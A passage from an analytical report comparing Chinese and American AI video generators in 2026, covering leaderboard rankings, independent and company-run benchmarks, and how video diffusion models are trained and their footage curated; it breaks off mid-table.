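The newspaper's sentence is therefore right about two of its three models. Seedance 2.0 and HappyHorse had the highest scores on Arena, so "scored highly" understates their results. The sentence is wrong about Kling if it refers to text-to-video, and overstates Kling's results if it refers to image-to-video. It would have been accurate for all three models if the Financial Times had cited Artificial Analysis instead of Arena, though Kling was level with the best American models there and well behind the two Chinese leaders.

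The article presented ByteDance and Kuaishou as the companies that had pulled ahead. The May rankings show ByteDance and Alibaba ahead, but Kuaishou's current model had at most matched Google's.

### Google takes first place back

Google presented Gemini Omni Flash at its developer conference on 19 May, two days after the article. The model accepts text, images, audio and video, and users can edit the resulting clips by describing changes in conversation. Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni* announced it for the Gemini app, the film-making tool Flow and YouTube Shorts. Developers got API access at the end of June.

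Google's model joined Arena's text-to-video board on 11 June, according to Arena's changelog. In Agentpedia's copy of that ranking, it had a rating of 1527, compared with 1466 for Seedance 2.0 and 1437 for HappyHorse. Its 61-point lead over Seedance corresponds to winning about 59% of comparisons between the two. The deeplearning.ai article *Google Pairs Nano Banana Update With Video API* gives the same rating.

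No Chinese model had led Arena's text-to-video leaderboard by 6 March, so Chinese models held first place for at most fourteen weeks. The Financial Times published its article near the end of that period.

The first score for Omni Flash came from only 2,649 votes, and Arena marked it as preliminary. The score fell as more votes came in, and by mid-November it was 1509, plus or minus 8, from 46,707 votes. Seedance 2.0 had 1483, also plus or minus 8. The early result had exaggerated Google's lead by more than half, but Google's model was still ahead, and the intervals still did not overlap.

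Google then released two newer versions. ITHome (2026), a Chinese technology site that publishes Arena's rankings every week, listed these leading models for 9 to 15 November:

| Place | Model | Company | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | Google | 1540 ± 16 |
| 2 | Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash | Google | 1513 ± 15 |
| 3 | Gemini Omni Flash | Google | 1509 ± 8 |
| 4 | FLUX 3 Video | Black Forest Labs | 1491 ± 17 |
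| 5 | Grok Imagine Video 1.5 (Agent) | SpaceXAI | 1488 ± 19 |
| 6 | Seedance 2.0 | ByteDance | 1483 ± 8 |
| 7 | Seedance 2.5 | ByteDance | 1479 ± 8 |
| 8 | Wan 3.0 | Alibaba | 1476 ± 12 |

SpaceXAI is the new name of xAI, and Black Forest Labs is a German start-up. ITHome doesn't say which of Arena's video boards it copied, but it must have been the text-to-video board, because the table includes Meta's Muse Video and the agent version of Grok, which Arena had added only to that board.

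The best Chinese model ranked sixth in November, but only 15 points separated fourth place from eighth, and all five intervals overlapped. The votes support only the conclusion that Google was ahead and that several companies from three countries were level behind it. Google's newest model was 57 points above Seedance 2.0 and should win about 58% of their comparisons. That lead was smaller than the 85 points by which Seedance 2.0 had led Google's best model in May.

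ByteDance's new model, Seedance 2.5, had not improved the company's position. Arena added it in August, and in November it scored four points below its predecessor. HappyHorse 1.0 had slipped to 12th, with a score of 1429. Kling 4.0 doesn't appear in the November table, which covers Chinese models down to 30th place, and Kuaishou's best entry was still Kling 2.5 Turbo, now in 30th. Arena's text-to-video board had not listed a current Kling model for most of a year.

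The ranking closest to December is for 23 to 29 November. ITHome (2026) reported that Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash was still first, with a score of 1540. The two Seedance models had each moved up a place, to fifth and sixth, and Wan 3.0 was seventh.

### Image-to-video has stayed closer

The image-to-video ranking was closer. In Agentpedia's copy for 23 June, Seedance 2.0 was first with 1474, followed by Google's Gemini Omni Flash with 1469 and xAI's Grok Imagine Video 1.5 with 1466. The margins of error were between 5 and 11 points, so there was no clear leader among the three. Two American companies had caught up with Seedance within about five weeks of the article.

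In the summer a third Chinese company joined the leaders. MiniMax, the start-up behind Hailuo, released its H3 model and published the weights so that others could run it. The Decoder's *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model to top an AI* reported that H3 ranked first in video editing and second in text-to-video on Artificial Analysis.

On Artificial Analysis's August board for image-to-video with sound, Seedance 2.0 led with 1191, followed by MiniMax H3 with 1184 and Gemini Omni Flash with 1182. Seven of the top ten models were Chinese. Without sound, Omni Flash was first with 1365 and MiniMax H3 second with 1346.

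By October, Artificial Analysis had added new models to its board for clips with sound, and the scores were even closer. MiniMax H3 had the top score, 1140, followed by FLUX 3 Max and Seedance 2.5 at 1138 and Google's Omni Flash 1.1 at 1132. The first seven models were within 19 points of each other, and six of them could plausibly have been first. Kling 3.0 had been third in text-to-video in the spring, but its highest-ranked version was now 17th. Google again led the board for clips without sound, 12 points ahead of MiniMax H3.

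Arena's voter rankings were similar. On an image-to-video board from the autumn, the Chinese model MiniMax H3 was nominally first with 1495, plus or minus 5, and Google was second with 1488, plus or minus 11. Google had taken the lead in text-to-video months earlier.

On 1 December Arena (2026) ranked Google first in image-to-video as well. Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash scored 1510, Kling 4.0 scored 1498, and MiniMax H3 and Seedance 2.5 both scored 1495. Google's 12-point lead over Kling amounts to about two extra wins in every hundred comparisons. Kling 4.0 was new, and new models usually have wide margins of error, so its second place is uncertain too. It was still Kuaishou's best result of the year on either of Arena's main boards, and a large improvement on Kling 3.0. The newspaper's sentence about Kling would have been correct in December if it had specified image-to-video.

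HappyHorse 1.0 had dropped to 13th, although its rating of 1443 was almost the same as in the spring. Of the three models the Financial Times named, only Seedance 2.0 was still in the top ten, in seventh place.

### First place or most of the top ten?

"Chinese companies lead" can mean that a Chinese model ranks first, or that Chinese models hold most of the top places. On Arena, sometimes only one of these has been true, most clearly in text-to-video in May and in image-to-video in December.

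| Arena board | First place | Chinese models in the top ten | American | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-video, 12 December 2025 | Google | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Text-to-video, 6 March 2026 | Google | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Text-to-video, 12 May 2026 | ByteDance | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Text-to-video, early September 2026 | Google | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Text-to-video, 9–15 November 2026 | Google | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Image-to-video, 6 March 2026 | xAI | 3 | 7 | 0 |
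| Image-to-video, autumn 2026 | MiniMax | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Image-to-video, 1 December 2026 | Google | 7 | 3 | 0 |

Chinese models were stronger at the very top in May, but there were more good ones by the end of the year. In May a Chinese model ranked first in text-to-video, although seven of the top ten entries were American. In December seven of the top ten in image-to-video were Chinese, but an American model ranked first.

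First place matters most to someone who wants the best single clip, but the top ten is a better measure of a national industry's strength, provided that multiple versions of one generator are counted once. Counted that way, the American position in image-to-video looks weaker. All three American entries in December's top ten were versions of Google's Gemini Omni Flash, and the next American model, from SpaceXAI, was 11th. The seven Chinese entries came from six companies: Kuaishou, MiniMax, ByteDance, Alibaba, Skywork and HiDream. More American companies placed in text-to-video, where SpaceXAI and Meta also had models in November's top ten.

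Which models count as Chinese is also less clear than the table suggests. The table shows four in November's top ten for text-to-video, but ITHome counted three. It left out SkyReels V4 from Skywork, which belongs to the Beijing company Kunlun.

The article compared China with the US, but the strongest newcomer to text-to-video after it was published, apart from Google's, was German. No German model was in the top ten of any board in May. In November, Black Forest Labs, a German company known for image generators, had the best text-to-video model outside Google, though its lead over SpaceXAI and ByteDance was within the margin of error. Its FLUX 3 Max was two points from first place on Artificial Analysis's image-to-video board with sound in October. Arena's voters liked the company's image-to-video clips less, and FLUX 3 was 12th on Arena's image-to-video board in December.

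Chinese models have their clearest lead among generators with open weights. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*, from November, MiniMax H3 scored 1159. Pika H3 Flex, from the American start-up Pika, was second with 1124, and a model from the Israeli company Lightricks was third with 939. MiniMax's 220-point lead over Lightricks corresponds to winning 78% of comparisons, a much larger advantage than Google has over its closest rivals on any of the general boards. The name of Pika's model suggests that Pika built it on MiniMax's published weights, which would make the highest-ranked American open model partly Chinese.

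## Do tests other than preference votes agree?

Other tests mostly agree with preference votes about Seedance 2.0, which beats the American generators of early 2026 in most tests where researchers score clips against set criteria or measure them with software. The same tests give much weaker support to a general Chinese lead, because Kling is sometimes behind Google's Veo 3.1 and OpenAI's Sora 2, and both American models beat Seedance at particular tasks. These tests can catch errors that voters overlook, since a viewer may choose a beautiful clip in which a dropped cup falls at the wrong speed.

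### The Hong Kong ranking

The AI evaluation lab at the University of Hong Kong's business school scored 12 video generators in a study led by Professor Zhenhui Jack Jiang. According to 72news.ru (2026), a Russian news site that summarised the South China Morning Post's report, Seedance 2.0 Pro came first for visual quality with 3.84 points out of five, ahead of Veo 3.1 (3.47) and Sora 2 Pro (3.27). With sound included, they scored 3.86, 3.51 and 3.35 respectively. ByteDance's technical paper describes only Seedance 2.0 and a faster version, so "Pro" is presumably the standard model.

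The lab used six measures: visual consistency, physical realism, aesthetics, instruction following, sound quality, and the match between sound and picture. Inc. Russia reported that Seedance came first on all six. Neither news site gives the number of prompts, the number of judges, or a margin of error, so it is hard to tell how reliable the 0.37-point lead over Veo is.

The Chinese business newspaper Yicai (2026) quoted Jiang in November as saying that Chinese video models led by a wide margin for the first time. That describes Seedance better than Chinese models in general, because MiniMax's Hailuo 2.3 ranked only ninth for quality. Hailuo came first and Seedance sixth in a separate safety test, which covered requests involving disinformation, violence, discrimination, illegal acts and copyright infringement.

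### Thirty-six dances

A ranking may not show that every model failed. The Markup's *How we tested and evaluated AI-generated dance videos*, from January 2026, describes a test of two American models, Sora 2 and Veo 3.1, and two Chinese ones, Kling 2.5 and Hailuo 2.3. Reporters wrote nine prompts, each for one dancer performing a named dance, such as the Macarena or the bird dance of the Cahuilla Band of Indians in California. They ran each prompt once on each model, producing 36 clips.

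One reviewer, sometimes with help from a second, marked each clip pass or fail on six questions, including whether the dancer's appearance stayed the same and whether the body moved realistically. Dancers who knew the cultural dances checked those clips. Somebody danced in 35 of the 36 clips. The other, from Kling, showed the lower half of a person doing side lunges. No clip showed the dance in the prompt, and detailed instructions for each step didn't help. Eleven clips had faults in motion or appearance, such as limbs that dissolved and formed again.

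The test is too small to rank the four models. Each model made nine clips, and one with the average fault rate of 31% could easily produce one faulty clip or five. The reporters also had ChatGPT edit the prompts to follow OpenAI's guide for Sora 2, which may have favoured Sora. But they had to remove words from three prompts because Sora's content filter blocked them. Google's filter flagged similar prompts in the Gemini app and Flow, but not when the reporters used the Veo API.

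Seedance 2.0 and Kling 3.0 came out after this test, so it can't show whether they overtook the American models. It does show that a model can generate a convincing human figure but get the movement wrong. Choreographer Emma Andre called one of Veo's clips "staggeringly lifelike", although it didn't contain the movement the prompt specified.

### Can the models work out what happens next?

*WorldReasonBench* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested whether video generators can predict the consequences of an action. Each of its 436 cases starts with a picture and an instruction. In one, a person quickly pulls away a tablecloth, and the generator has to show what happens. An AI model watches the clip and answers five to seven questions about it, and a second AI step marks the answers against a key.

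The main score combines the share of correct answers, A, with accuracy on questions about the order and causes of events, D:

Score = A^0.8 × D^0.2

This formula slightly lowers the score of a model that draws the right objects but gets the events wrong. Seedance 2.0 got 41.2% of the answers right and did somewhat worse on order and causes, for a final score of 39.8. These are the results for the five proprietary models:

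| Kind of case | Seedance 2.0 | Veo 3.1 Fast | Sora 2 | Kling | Wan 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 43.2 | 55.0 | 36.9 | 42.2 | 35.2 |
| Human behaviour | 35.9 | 35.1 | 44.7 | 32.5 | 34.5 |
| Logic | 31.7 | 25.7 | 25.9 | 22.4 | 26.2 |
| Text and data | 47.6 | 28.6 | 37.3 | 35.7 | 35.5 |
| Overall | 39.8 | 35.3 | 34.3 | 32.7 | 32.4 |

Seedance won overall, but Google's model was almost 12 points ahead of it on world knowledge and OpenAI's was almost nine ahead on human behaviour. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the cases, Seedance came first overall 89% of the time. The order of the other four was uncertain. Google's entry was the faster version of Veo 3.1, and the paper gives no version number for Kling.

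Fifteen trained annotators separately rated clips for reasoning, consistency over time and appearance. Wu and colleagues derived about 6,000 pairwise preferences from these ratings and calculated Elo-style scores. Seedance again came first, with 1471, followed by Veo 3.1 Fast with 1253 and Kling with 1240. Sora 2's eight-second clips scored 1118, behind Wan 2.6.

However, an AI judge that compared the clips in pairs ranked Sora 2 first and Seedance third. The researchers attribute this partly to the judge seeing only eight frames per clip. Sora's clips were longer, so the eight frames covered more events, which the judge often mistook for better reasoning. The judge also missed smooth motion between frames, which the annotators had rewarded in Seedance. The annotators had ranked the same Sora clips fifth, which is a good reason to distrust any automatic ranking that nobody has checked against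 human judgments.

### Measuring a fall

Software can score videos without judgements of taste if the correct path of each object is known. For *RigidBench*, Jain and Wu (2026) used a physics simulator to create 100 short scenes in which objects fall, bounce, roll down ramps or hit each other. They gave eight image-to-video models the first frame of each scene and a description of the motion. Software then tracked the objects in each generated clip and compared them with the simulation on ten measures.

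One measure divides the error in an object's three-dimensional path by the average distance between where the moving objects should start and finish. A score of 2 means the typical error is twice that distance. Seedance 2.0 Fast had the lowest error, 1.98, followed by the standard Seedance 2.0 with 2.02. xAI's Grok Imagine had 2.30, Veo 3.1 had 2.47 and Kling 3.0 had 2.76. Even the best model was therefore far from the correct path. Every model did worst on free fall, even though only one object moves, because an early mistake affects most of the remaining path.

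The two Seedance versions led on six of the ten measures. Depth was the only measure an American model won, with Veo 3.1 ahead of Alibaba's older Wan 2.2 by a tiny margin. Kling 3.0 led on two-dimensional paths by an even smaller margin, but both versions of Veo and Grok beat it on three-dimensional paths.

Wan 2.2 scored best on the other two measures, which compare whole frames with the simulation. On one of these, both Seedance versions scored far lower (0.735 and 0.722) than the other models, which all scored at least 0.879. This measure is a weak test of motion, because when the camera is fixed and the object is small, a clip in which nothing moves would still match most of each frame. Across the eight models, those whose frames were more similar to the simulation tended to have larger path errors.

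Jain and Wu measure how closely a clip matches one simulated outcome, so a clip loses points if a ball bounces a little higher than in the simulation, even if the bounce is plausible. Their results are good evidence that Seedance follows a specified motion more closely than its rivals, but weaker evidence that its clips look more physically realistic.

### ByteDance and Google test themselves

ByteDance tested Seedance 2.0 on SeedVideoBench 2.0, a benchmark it designed with people from the media industry. Automated tools scored measures such as motion stability, and experts judged aesthetics without knowing which model had made each clip. Seedance scored 3.75 out of five for motion in text-to-video, against 3.10 for Kling 3.0, 2.73 for Veo 3.1 and 2.69 for Sora 2 Pro. For following the prompt, Seedance scored 3.43, Sora 2.81, Kling 2.78 and Veo 2.59. The gap was wider in synchronising sound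 and picture, where Seedance scored 3.75 and no other company's model scored more than 2.78.

Google published no test results when it launched Gemini Omni Flash in May. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash*, the model's official description, said results would come with the API release and listed problems with complex motion, accurate text and consistency across edits. *Google Pairs Nano Banana Update With Video API* reports the later results, which came from human raters. The raters put Omni Flash first for overall preference and instruction following on MovieGenBench, a public set of 1,003 prompts from Meta. On 355 image-text pairs from another benchmark, VBench, it tied for first with Grok Imagine and Kling. Because the raters chose the clips they preferred, these studies are closer to Arena's votes than to ByteDance's scoring.

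| Maker and task | Test material | Result for the maker's model |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, text-to-video | About 326 prompts | First on all six measures |
| ByteDance, image-to-video | About 278 prompts | First on all six measures |
| ByteDance, video editing | Number not stated | First on two measures, but behind two Kling models in following the request |
| Google, text-to-video | 1,003 prompts | First |
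| Google, image-to-video | 355 image-text pairs | Tied for first with Grok Imagine and Kling |
| Google, video editing | 504 examples | First |

ByteDance doesn't say how many prompts it used, but its percentages are consistent with 326 text-to-video clips each for Seedance and Kling, 315 for Sora 2 Pro and 289 for Veo 3.1. It doesn't explain why the American models would have fewer. Content filters may have blocked the missing clips, in which case the refusals didn't affect the scores.

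American models won some parts of ByteDance's test. Sora 2 Pro followed abstract prompts better than Seedance, scoring 4.17 against 3.86, although the averages suggest that each model was scored on only six or seven clips. Veo 3.1 was clearly better at extending videos, scoring 2.78 out of three for following the task against Seedance's 1.93. However, Veo could extend only clips it had made itself, while Seedance accepted any uploaded video.

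ByteDance's ranking of its competitors may be more informative than its scores for its own model, because ByteDance has no obvious reason to favour Kuaishou over Google. Kuaishou's Kling 3.0 beat Google's Veo 3.1 on all six measures in text-to-video and on five of six in image-to-video. Kling won on three measures and lost on three against Sora 2 Pro in text-to-video.

### Why makers win their own tests

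A company can win its own test without cheating, because it usually tests the abilities it has worked on. SeedVideoBench, for example, includes Chinese dialects, Chinese opera and the voices of Chinese variety shows. Veo 3.1 scored only 1.29 for following sound instructions in opera prompts. But Seedance also led in English, with 4.25 against 3.64 for Sora and 3.00 for Veo, so the choice of languages explains only part of its advantage.

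Companies also use their tests to improve their models during development. ByteDance asked evaluators to distinguish Seedance's clips from real footage, then used the results to adjust how the clips looked. A model improved this way will tend to do well when similar evaluators apply similar standards. Google used other organisations' prompts, which limited its freedom to choose easy tasks, but it still controlled the comparison.

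Timing also favors the company running the test, because it normally compares its newest model with whatever its competitors have already released. It also has little reason to publish a comparison that it loses. Google's raters put Omni Flash first in video editing, while Arena's voters preferred Seedance 2.0, by 1377 points to 1347. It is unclear from the account of Google's study whether Seedance was included.

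The Hong Kong scores give a rough idea of how much ByteDance gained from testing itself. In ByteDance's test, Seedance led Veo 3.1 by an average of 0.88 points across three picture measures for text-to-video, more than twice its 0.37-point lead in Hong Kong. Both tests used a five-point scale, though their judges may have applied it differently. ByteDance's charts can still influence outside opinion, and Asia Society used the company's comparison to illustrate its February argument about China's lead.

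### What the tests leave open

The Hong Kong lab, the annotators for WorldReasonBench and the software in RigidBench all rated Seedance 2.0 above a version of Veo 3.1. They judged different things, so a shared taste for glossy clips can't easily explain the result. Kling's results against Veo were mixed. It was behind on three-dimensional paths in RigidBench, roughly level among WorldReasonBench's annotators, and clearly ahead only in ByteDance's tests. HappyHorse, which did well in public votes, doesn't appear in WorldReasonBench, RigidBench or SeedVideoBench.

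Independent tests have covered sound and longer stories much less than short, single scenes. The Hong Kong lab scored how well sound matched the picture, but the news accounts don't give those scores separately. RigidBench's clips last only two seconds and have no dialogue. Like the public votes, these outside tests don't measure whether a character keeps the same face and voice across many shots. ByteDance evaluated the choice and order of shots, but only within the 15 seconds that Seedance can generate.

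Newer models have had even less testing outside the public votes. In *Google Omni vs Seedance Omni*, Curious Refuge, a company that teaches AI film-making, preferred Seedance to Gemini Omni Flash for lip-syncing, where Google's model changed the uploaded voice. That was one of a handful of examples, too few to settle which model is better.

Seedance 2.5 makes 30-second clips and can extend them repeatedly, according to ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026). Google's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control* also announced a way to continue existing scenes. ByteDance's test of video extension compared only the two models' predecessors, and Google's won. Google's return to first place on Arena rests almost entirely on public votes and Google's own raters, so it has less outside support than Seedance's lead had in the spring.

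## How is a video generator trained, and what does the footage contribute?

A developer trains a video generator by giving a neural network many millions of clips with written descriptions and adjusting the network's internal numbers until it can turn random noise into a clip that fits a description. The network learns from the footage how skaters land and how cloth folds. How well it learns also depends on the descriptions, the selection of clips, the design of the network and the tuning that follows. A company can lead its rivals in any of these without having more footage.

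The most complete public accounts describe older models than the three in the Financial Times article. ByteDance's *Seedance 1.0* (2025) and Alibaba's *Wan* (2025) cover the process from raw footage to finished model. Kuaishou's *Kling-Omni* (2025) describes Kling O1, which came out shortly before Kling 3.0. The three companies trained these older models in broadly the same steps, so they probably trained their newer ones that way too.

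### Compressing the clip

A five-second clip at 16 frames a second has 80 frames, plus an opening one. At a resolution of 1280 by 720, each frame has 921,600 pixels, and each pixel needs three numbers, for red, green and blue. The whole clip is about 224 million numbers, far too many for the main network to process directly.

An autoencoder compresses each clip before the main network processes it. Its encoder turns the clip into a compact form, and its decoder rebuilds the clip from that form. Developers train the two together by penalising differences between the original and the rebuilt clip. In *Wan*, the encoder shrinks height and width by a factor of eight and merges every four frames into one, except for the opening frame, which it handles separately. Each remaining position has 16 numbers instead of a pixel's three colour values. The main network then groups these positions into two-by-two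 blocks called tokens.

| Form of the clip | Frames | Height × width | Numbers per position | Total numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 81 | 720 × 1280 | 3 | 223,948,800 |
| Compressed | 21 | 90 × 160 | 16 | 4,838,400 |
| Grouped into 75,600 tokens | 21 | 45 × 80 | 64 | 4,838,400 |

The network therefore works with about a forty-sixth of the original numbers. ByteDance compresses further, and by the ratios in *Seedance 1.0*, the same clip would take up about 3.6 million numbers, also at 75,600 positions. Because the encoder treats the opening frame separately, it can process a photograph as a one-frame video, so developers can also train on still pictures.

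The decoder can't restore detail that the encoder discarded during compression, so the autoencoder limits how sharp and realistic any generated clip can be, however good the training footage was.

### Turning noise into a clip

The main network is a diffusion transformer. Transformers are also the basis of most language models, and their central operation, attention, compares tokens with one another. Attention helps the network keep a skater's jacket the same colour from the first frame to the last, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of tokens. Attention makes about 5.7 billion comparisons among all 75,600 tokens. A ten-second clip has 147,600 tokens and needs 3.8 times as many comparisons. With a million tokens, attention can take up 95% of the training time, according to *Wan*.

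ByteDance reduced this work in Seedance 1.0 by using separate layers for comparisons within a frame and across frames. The model also generates clips at 480p first, and a second diffusion network enlarges them to 720p or 1080p.

ByteDance and Alibaba both train with a method called flow matching. The training program takes a compressed clip x₁ from the footage, generates random noise x₀ of the same size, and picks a number t between 0 and 1. It then mixes the clip and the noise:

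x_t = t·x₁ + (1 − t)·x₀

At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the clean clip. The network u receives the mixture, the value of t and the caption c. It has to predict the direction from the noise to the clip, which is x₁ − x₀. Training reduces the average squared error of this prediction:

Loss = average of ‖u(x_t, c, t) − (x₁ − x₀)‖²

Suppose one of the 4.8 million numbers is 0.8 in the clip and −0.4 in the noise. With t = 0.25, the mixture is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × (−0.4) = −0.1. The correct prediction is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. Adding the remaining three-quarters of 1.2 to the mixture gives the number in the clip, −0.1 + 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.8.

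To make a new clip, the program starts with pure noise and repeatedly changes it by a small step in a direction the network computes each time. The decoder then converts the result into pixels. The program doesn't use the training footage during this process, so whatever the footage contributed is now in the network's internal numbers.

The squared error is also why captions matter so much. Many clips could fit the same noisy mixture and caption, and the prediction with the lowest error is the average of the directions towards all those clips. If the caption for a clip of a skater is only "a woman on ice", the network has to average over figure skaters, hockey players and people who have slipped. A precise caption leaves fewer possibilities, so the network can learn more from the same clip.

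Developers work up to full-size video in stages. ByteDance trained Seedance 1.0 on small still images first, then added clips of 3 to 12 seconds at 12 frames a second, raised the resolution, and finally moved to 24 frames a second. Alibaba also began with images, followed by five-second clips at three increasing resolutions. The network can therefore learn much of how things look from photographs, but it can learn how they move only from video.

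### Prompts, pictures and sound

A text encoder converts the caption into numbers that the transformer can use. Training captions are long and detailed, but users often type only a few words. ByteDance therefore trained Qwen2.5-14B, a language model from its rival Alibaba, to expand each prompt into the style of the captions. Kling O1 has a similar component. *Kling-Omni* says it makes videos livelier and more detailed, but gives no figures to support this. When two generators are given the same short prompt, their main networks may receive quite different descriptions, so one clip may be better partly because its prompt was rewritten better.

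For image-to-video, ByteDance supplies the picture as a clean frame alongside the noise, with a mask that marks it as a frame to follow. Any clip can be used as a training example, because its first frame can serve as the picture. Image-to-video made up 20% of the main training of Seedance 1.0 and 40% of a later stage. Some captions in that later stage described only the motion, since the picture already showed everything else.

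*Seedance 1.5 pro* (2025) describes a diffusion transformer for native audio, with one branch for the picture, one for the sound, and a module that connects them. Such a network needs footage whose sound matches the picture. A recording of someone talking to the camera is useful, but the network learns little about how footsteps sound from a clip with a pop song laid over it. ByteDance prioritized clips whose sound and picture matched, and captioned both.

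The makers have published less about how their newest models produce sound. Team Seedance calls the design of Seedance 2.0 "unified" but doesn't explain it. Kling AI's marketing page *Everything You Need to Know About Kling VIDEO 3.0 Omni* describes a single training framework for text-to-video, image-to-video and sound, but gives no technical detail.

### Preference tuning and speed

A network trained only on footage imitates all of it, including the dull parts. Preference tuning pushes it towards the kind of clips people like best. For Kling O1, Kuaishou generated several clips from the same request with different random noise, and asked people to pick the best and worst. It then used direct preference optimisation, which makes outputs like the preferred clip more likely and outputs like the rejected one less likely. Kuaishou repeated this over several rounds, with motion and the soundness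 of the picture as the main criteria.

For Seedance 1.0, ByteDance instead trained three "reward models" on people's choices. One scores how well the clip fits the prompt and whether bodies and objects hold together, another scores motion, and the third scores beauty from selected frames. The generator then learns to raise a combination of the three scores. Separate scores are useful because improving one quality can worsen another. *Seedance 1.5 pro* reports that several leading models make slow-motion clips, which look steadier but less lively.

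Preference tuning relies mainly on judgements of the model's own clips, so a company can do it without a large library of footage. A popular product still helps, because it can supply requests that people really make. ByteDance took some of its prompts for this stage from online users.

Neither company reports how much preference tuning improved its model in an independent test. *Seedance 1.0* shows the reward scores rising during training, as expected, because the training maximises them. ByteDance also found its approach better than three common alternatives, but didn't publish by how much. Preference tuning may explain a good part of a model's success in public votes, because voters favour the same sort of appeal, but these reports don't include enough data to estimate how much.

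The last step is distillation, which trains a faster "student" network to reach the original network's result in a few large steps instead of many small ones. Kling O1 needed 150 passes through the network to make a clip before distillation and 10 afterwards. ByteDance combined distillation with other speedups to make Seedance 1.0 about ten times faster, and a five-second clip at 1080p then took 41.4 seconds to generate on an Nvidia L20 chip. Experts rated the distilled model about as highly as the original for motion, picture quality and fit to the prompt.

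### From raw footage to training clips

*Wan* reports that Alibaba started with billions of videos and images, but doesn't give separate numbers. Kuaishou used an automated system to search the internet for related material, such as several pictures of the same subject. Raw videos are poor training material until the developer has cut, cleaned and described them.

Software first looks for cuts and splits each video there. If it misses one, the network learns that a kitchen can suddenly turn into a beach. In *Koala-36M*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), most of them from Kuaishou, tested their own transition detector against PySceneDetect, an open-source tool, on 10,000 clips they had labelled. Their detector found 94% of the transitions, while two versions of PySceneDetect found 31% and 41%. Of the transitions it reported, 75% were real, compared with 59% for each version of PySceneDetect.

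The training clips vary in length. Alibaba discarded videos of four seconds or less. ByteDance allowed clips of up to 12 seconds for Seedance 1.0. Some of these contained several shots, each with its own caption, so that the model could learn to change camera angle within a scene. *Conditional Residual Prediction* (2026), a paper on a newer training method, used single shots of five to six seconds.

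The next step is to remove logos, subtitles and watermarks, which a generator would otherwise learn to draw. ByteDance crops them out of the frame. Alibaba crops out watermarks and black borders, and drops material with too much text on it. It also removes AI-generated images because it found that even a share of less than 10% clearly damaged the model, though it doesn't publish the measurements. If AI-made video has the same effect, footage from before such clips became common is now more valuable. Alibaba's filters, which also check for blur, exposure, beauty and unsuitable content, removed about half of its original material.

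Developers also remove duplicates. ByteDance groups clips that look alike and show the same thing, and keeps only the best clip from each group. A video that thousands of accounts have reposted therefore counts once.

People's judgements help to sort the remaining clips by quality. Alibaba divided its material into 100 groups so that unusual subjects wouldn't disappear, had people score samples from one to five, and trained a model to score the rest. It also sorted videos into six classes by motion. Interviews and other nearly static videos are often well made but teach little about movement, so Alibaba used fewer of them. It also used fewer aerial shots in which only the camera moves, and excluded crowded street scenes and shaky amateur recordings.

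Wang and colleagues had eight experts rate a sample of clips for their suitability as training material. The experts gave lower marks if the moving area covered less than 30% of the frame, if the camera shook, or if the clip had subtitles, logos or special effects. A model trained on these ratings then scored all 48 million clips in the collection, and the team kept 36 million.

Because of these standards, a library's size is a less reliable measure of its value. A typical short video, in which someone talks into a phone with captions on the screen and a song in the background, makes a poor training clip. Clips that are good in every respect are rare, according to *Beyond the Golden Data* (2026). The paper proposes using clips with good motion but a poor picture, or the reverse, at different stages of denoising instead of discarding them. But the rarity of good clips is also a reason to own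 a huge library, since a company that can use only a small part of its footage needs a lot of it, especially for uncommon actions.

Software then writes a caption for each clip. Captions in Panda-70M, a large public collection, average 13 words, while those in Koala-36M average 202. The longer captions cover the subject, its actions, the surroundings, the visual style, the camera and relevant knowledge about the world. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, to write the first examples, then trained their own captioning model on them. *Conditional Residual Prediction* used long captions 60% of the time, medium ones 30% and short ones 10%.

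Developers then balance the subjects in the clips. If half the clips show faces, the network spends half its training on faces. ByteDance uses fewer clips of common subjects, shows the network rare ones more often, and looks for more footage where it has too little. A large, searchable video service could make that footage easier to find.

Finally, the developer chooses a small set of excellent clips for fine-tuning, a short further round of training. ByteDance collected clips in several hundred categories for Seedance 1.0 and had people check the captions. It trained separate models on different parts of this set and merged them. Alibaba selected millions of videos with simple movements and millions with complex ones. *Conditional Residual Prediction* used about 15 million clips in its main experiments and 500,000 to fine-tune the scaled-up model. A film studio or stock-footage company could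 supply much of a set that size, so a short-video platform has less of an advantage at this stage than in the main training.

### Where the makers say their footage came from

| Account | Stated origin of the footage | Stated amount |
|---|---|---|
| *Seedance 1.0* | Public and licensed collections | None |
| *Seedance 1.5 pro* | None | None |
| Team Seedance, on Seedance 2.0 | None | None |
| *Kling-Omni* | Real-world videos and images, including material from the internet, plus synthetic examples | None |
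| *Wan* | "Internal copyrighted sources" and publicly accessible data | Billions of videos and images |
| Wang and colleagues | The raw videos behind Panda-70M | 48 million clips, 36 million after filtering |

None of these accounts mentions Douyin, TikTok or Kuaishou's app as a source, but the companies may still have used their users' videos. "Licensed" could cover videos that users uploaded under a platform's terms of service, and "public" could cover anything visible without a password. Alibaba's "internal copyrighted sources" might be videos it owns or has permission to use. The wording is consistent with the Financial Times's explanation but doesn't confirm it.

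ByteDance has become less open as its models have improved. *Seedance 1.0* has a chapter on data, with a diagram of the pipeline. *Seedance 1.5 pro* has a paragraph on data, and the paper on Seedance 2.0 has only an introduction and an evaluation. There may be no technical account of HappyHorse. *SPARC* (2026), a November paper on camera control in AI video, cites only the product's website for it.

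Kuaishou's Koala-36M is a partial exception to this secrecy, because the team released the dataset and the code. But the team built it for research from the same raw videos as an existing public dataset, so it doesn't show what Kuaishou used to train Kling.

### Which part of the data makes the difference?

To test what the footage contributes, Wang and colleagues trained the same small generator from scratch on different versions of the data and scored its clips with VBench, an automatic test. VBench gives a quality score for traits like steadiness and sharpness, and a semantic score for whether the clip shows what the prompt describes. Quality counts four times as much as semantics in the total score.

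| Training data | Clips | Quality | Semantic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
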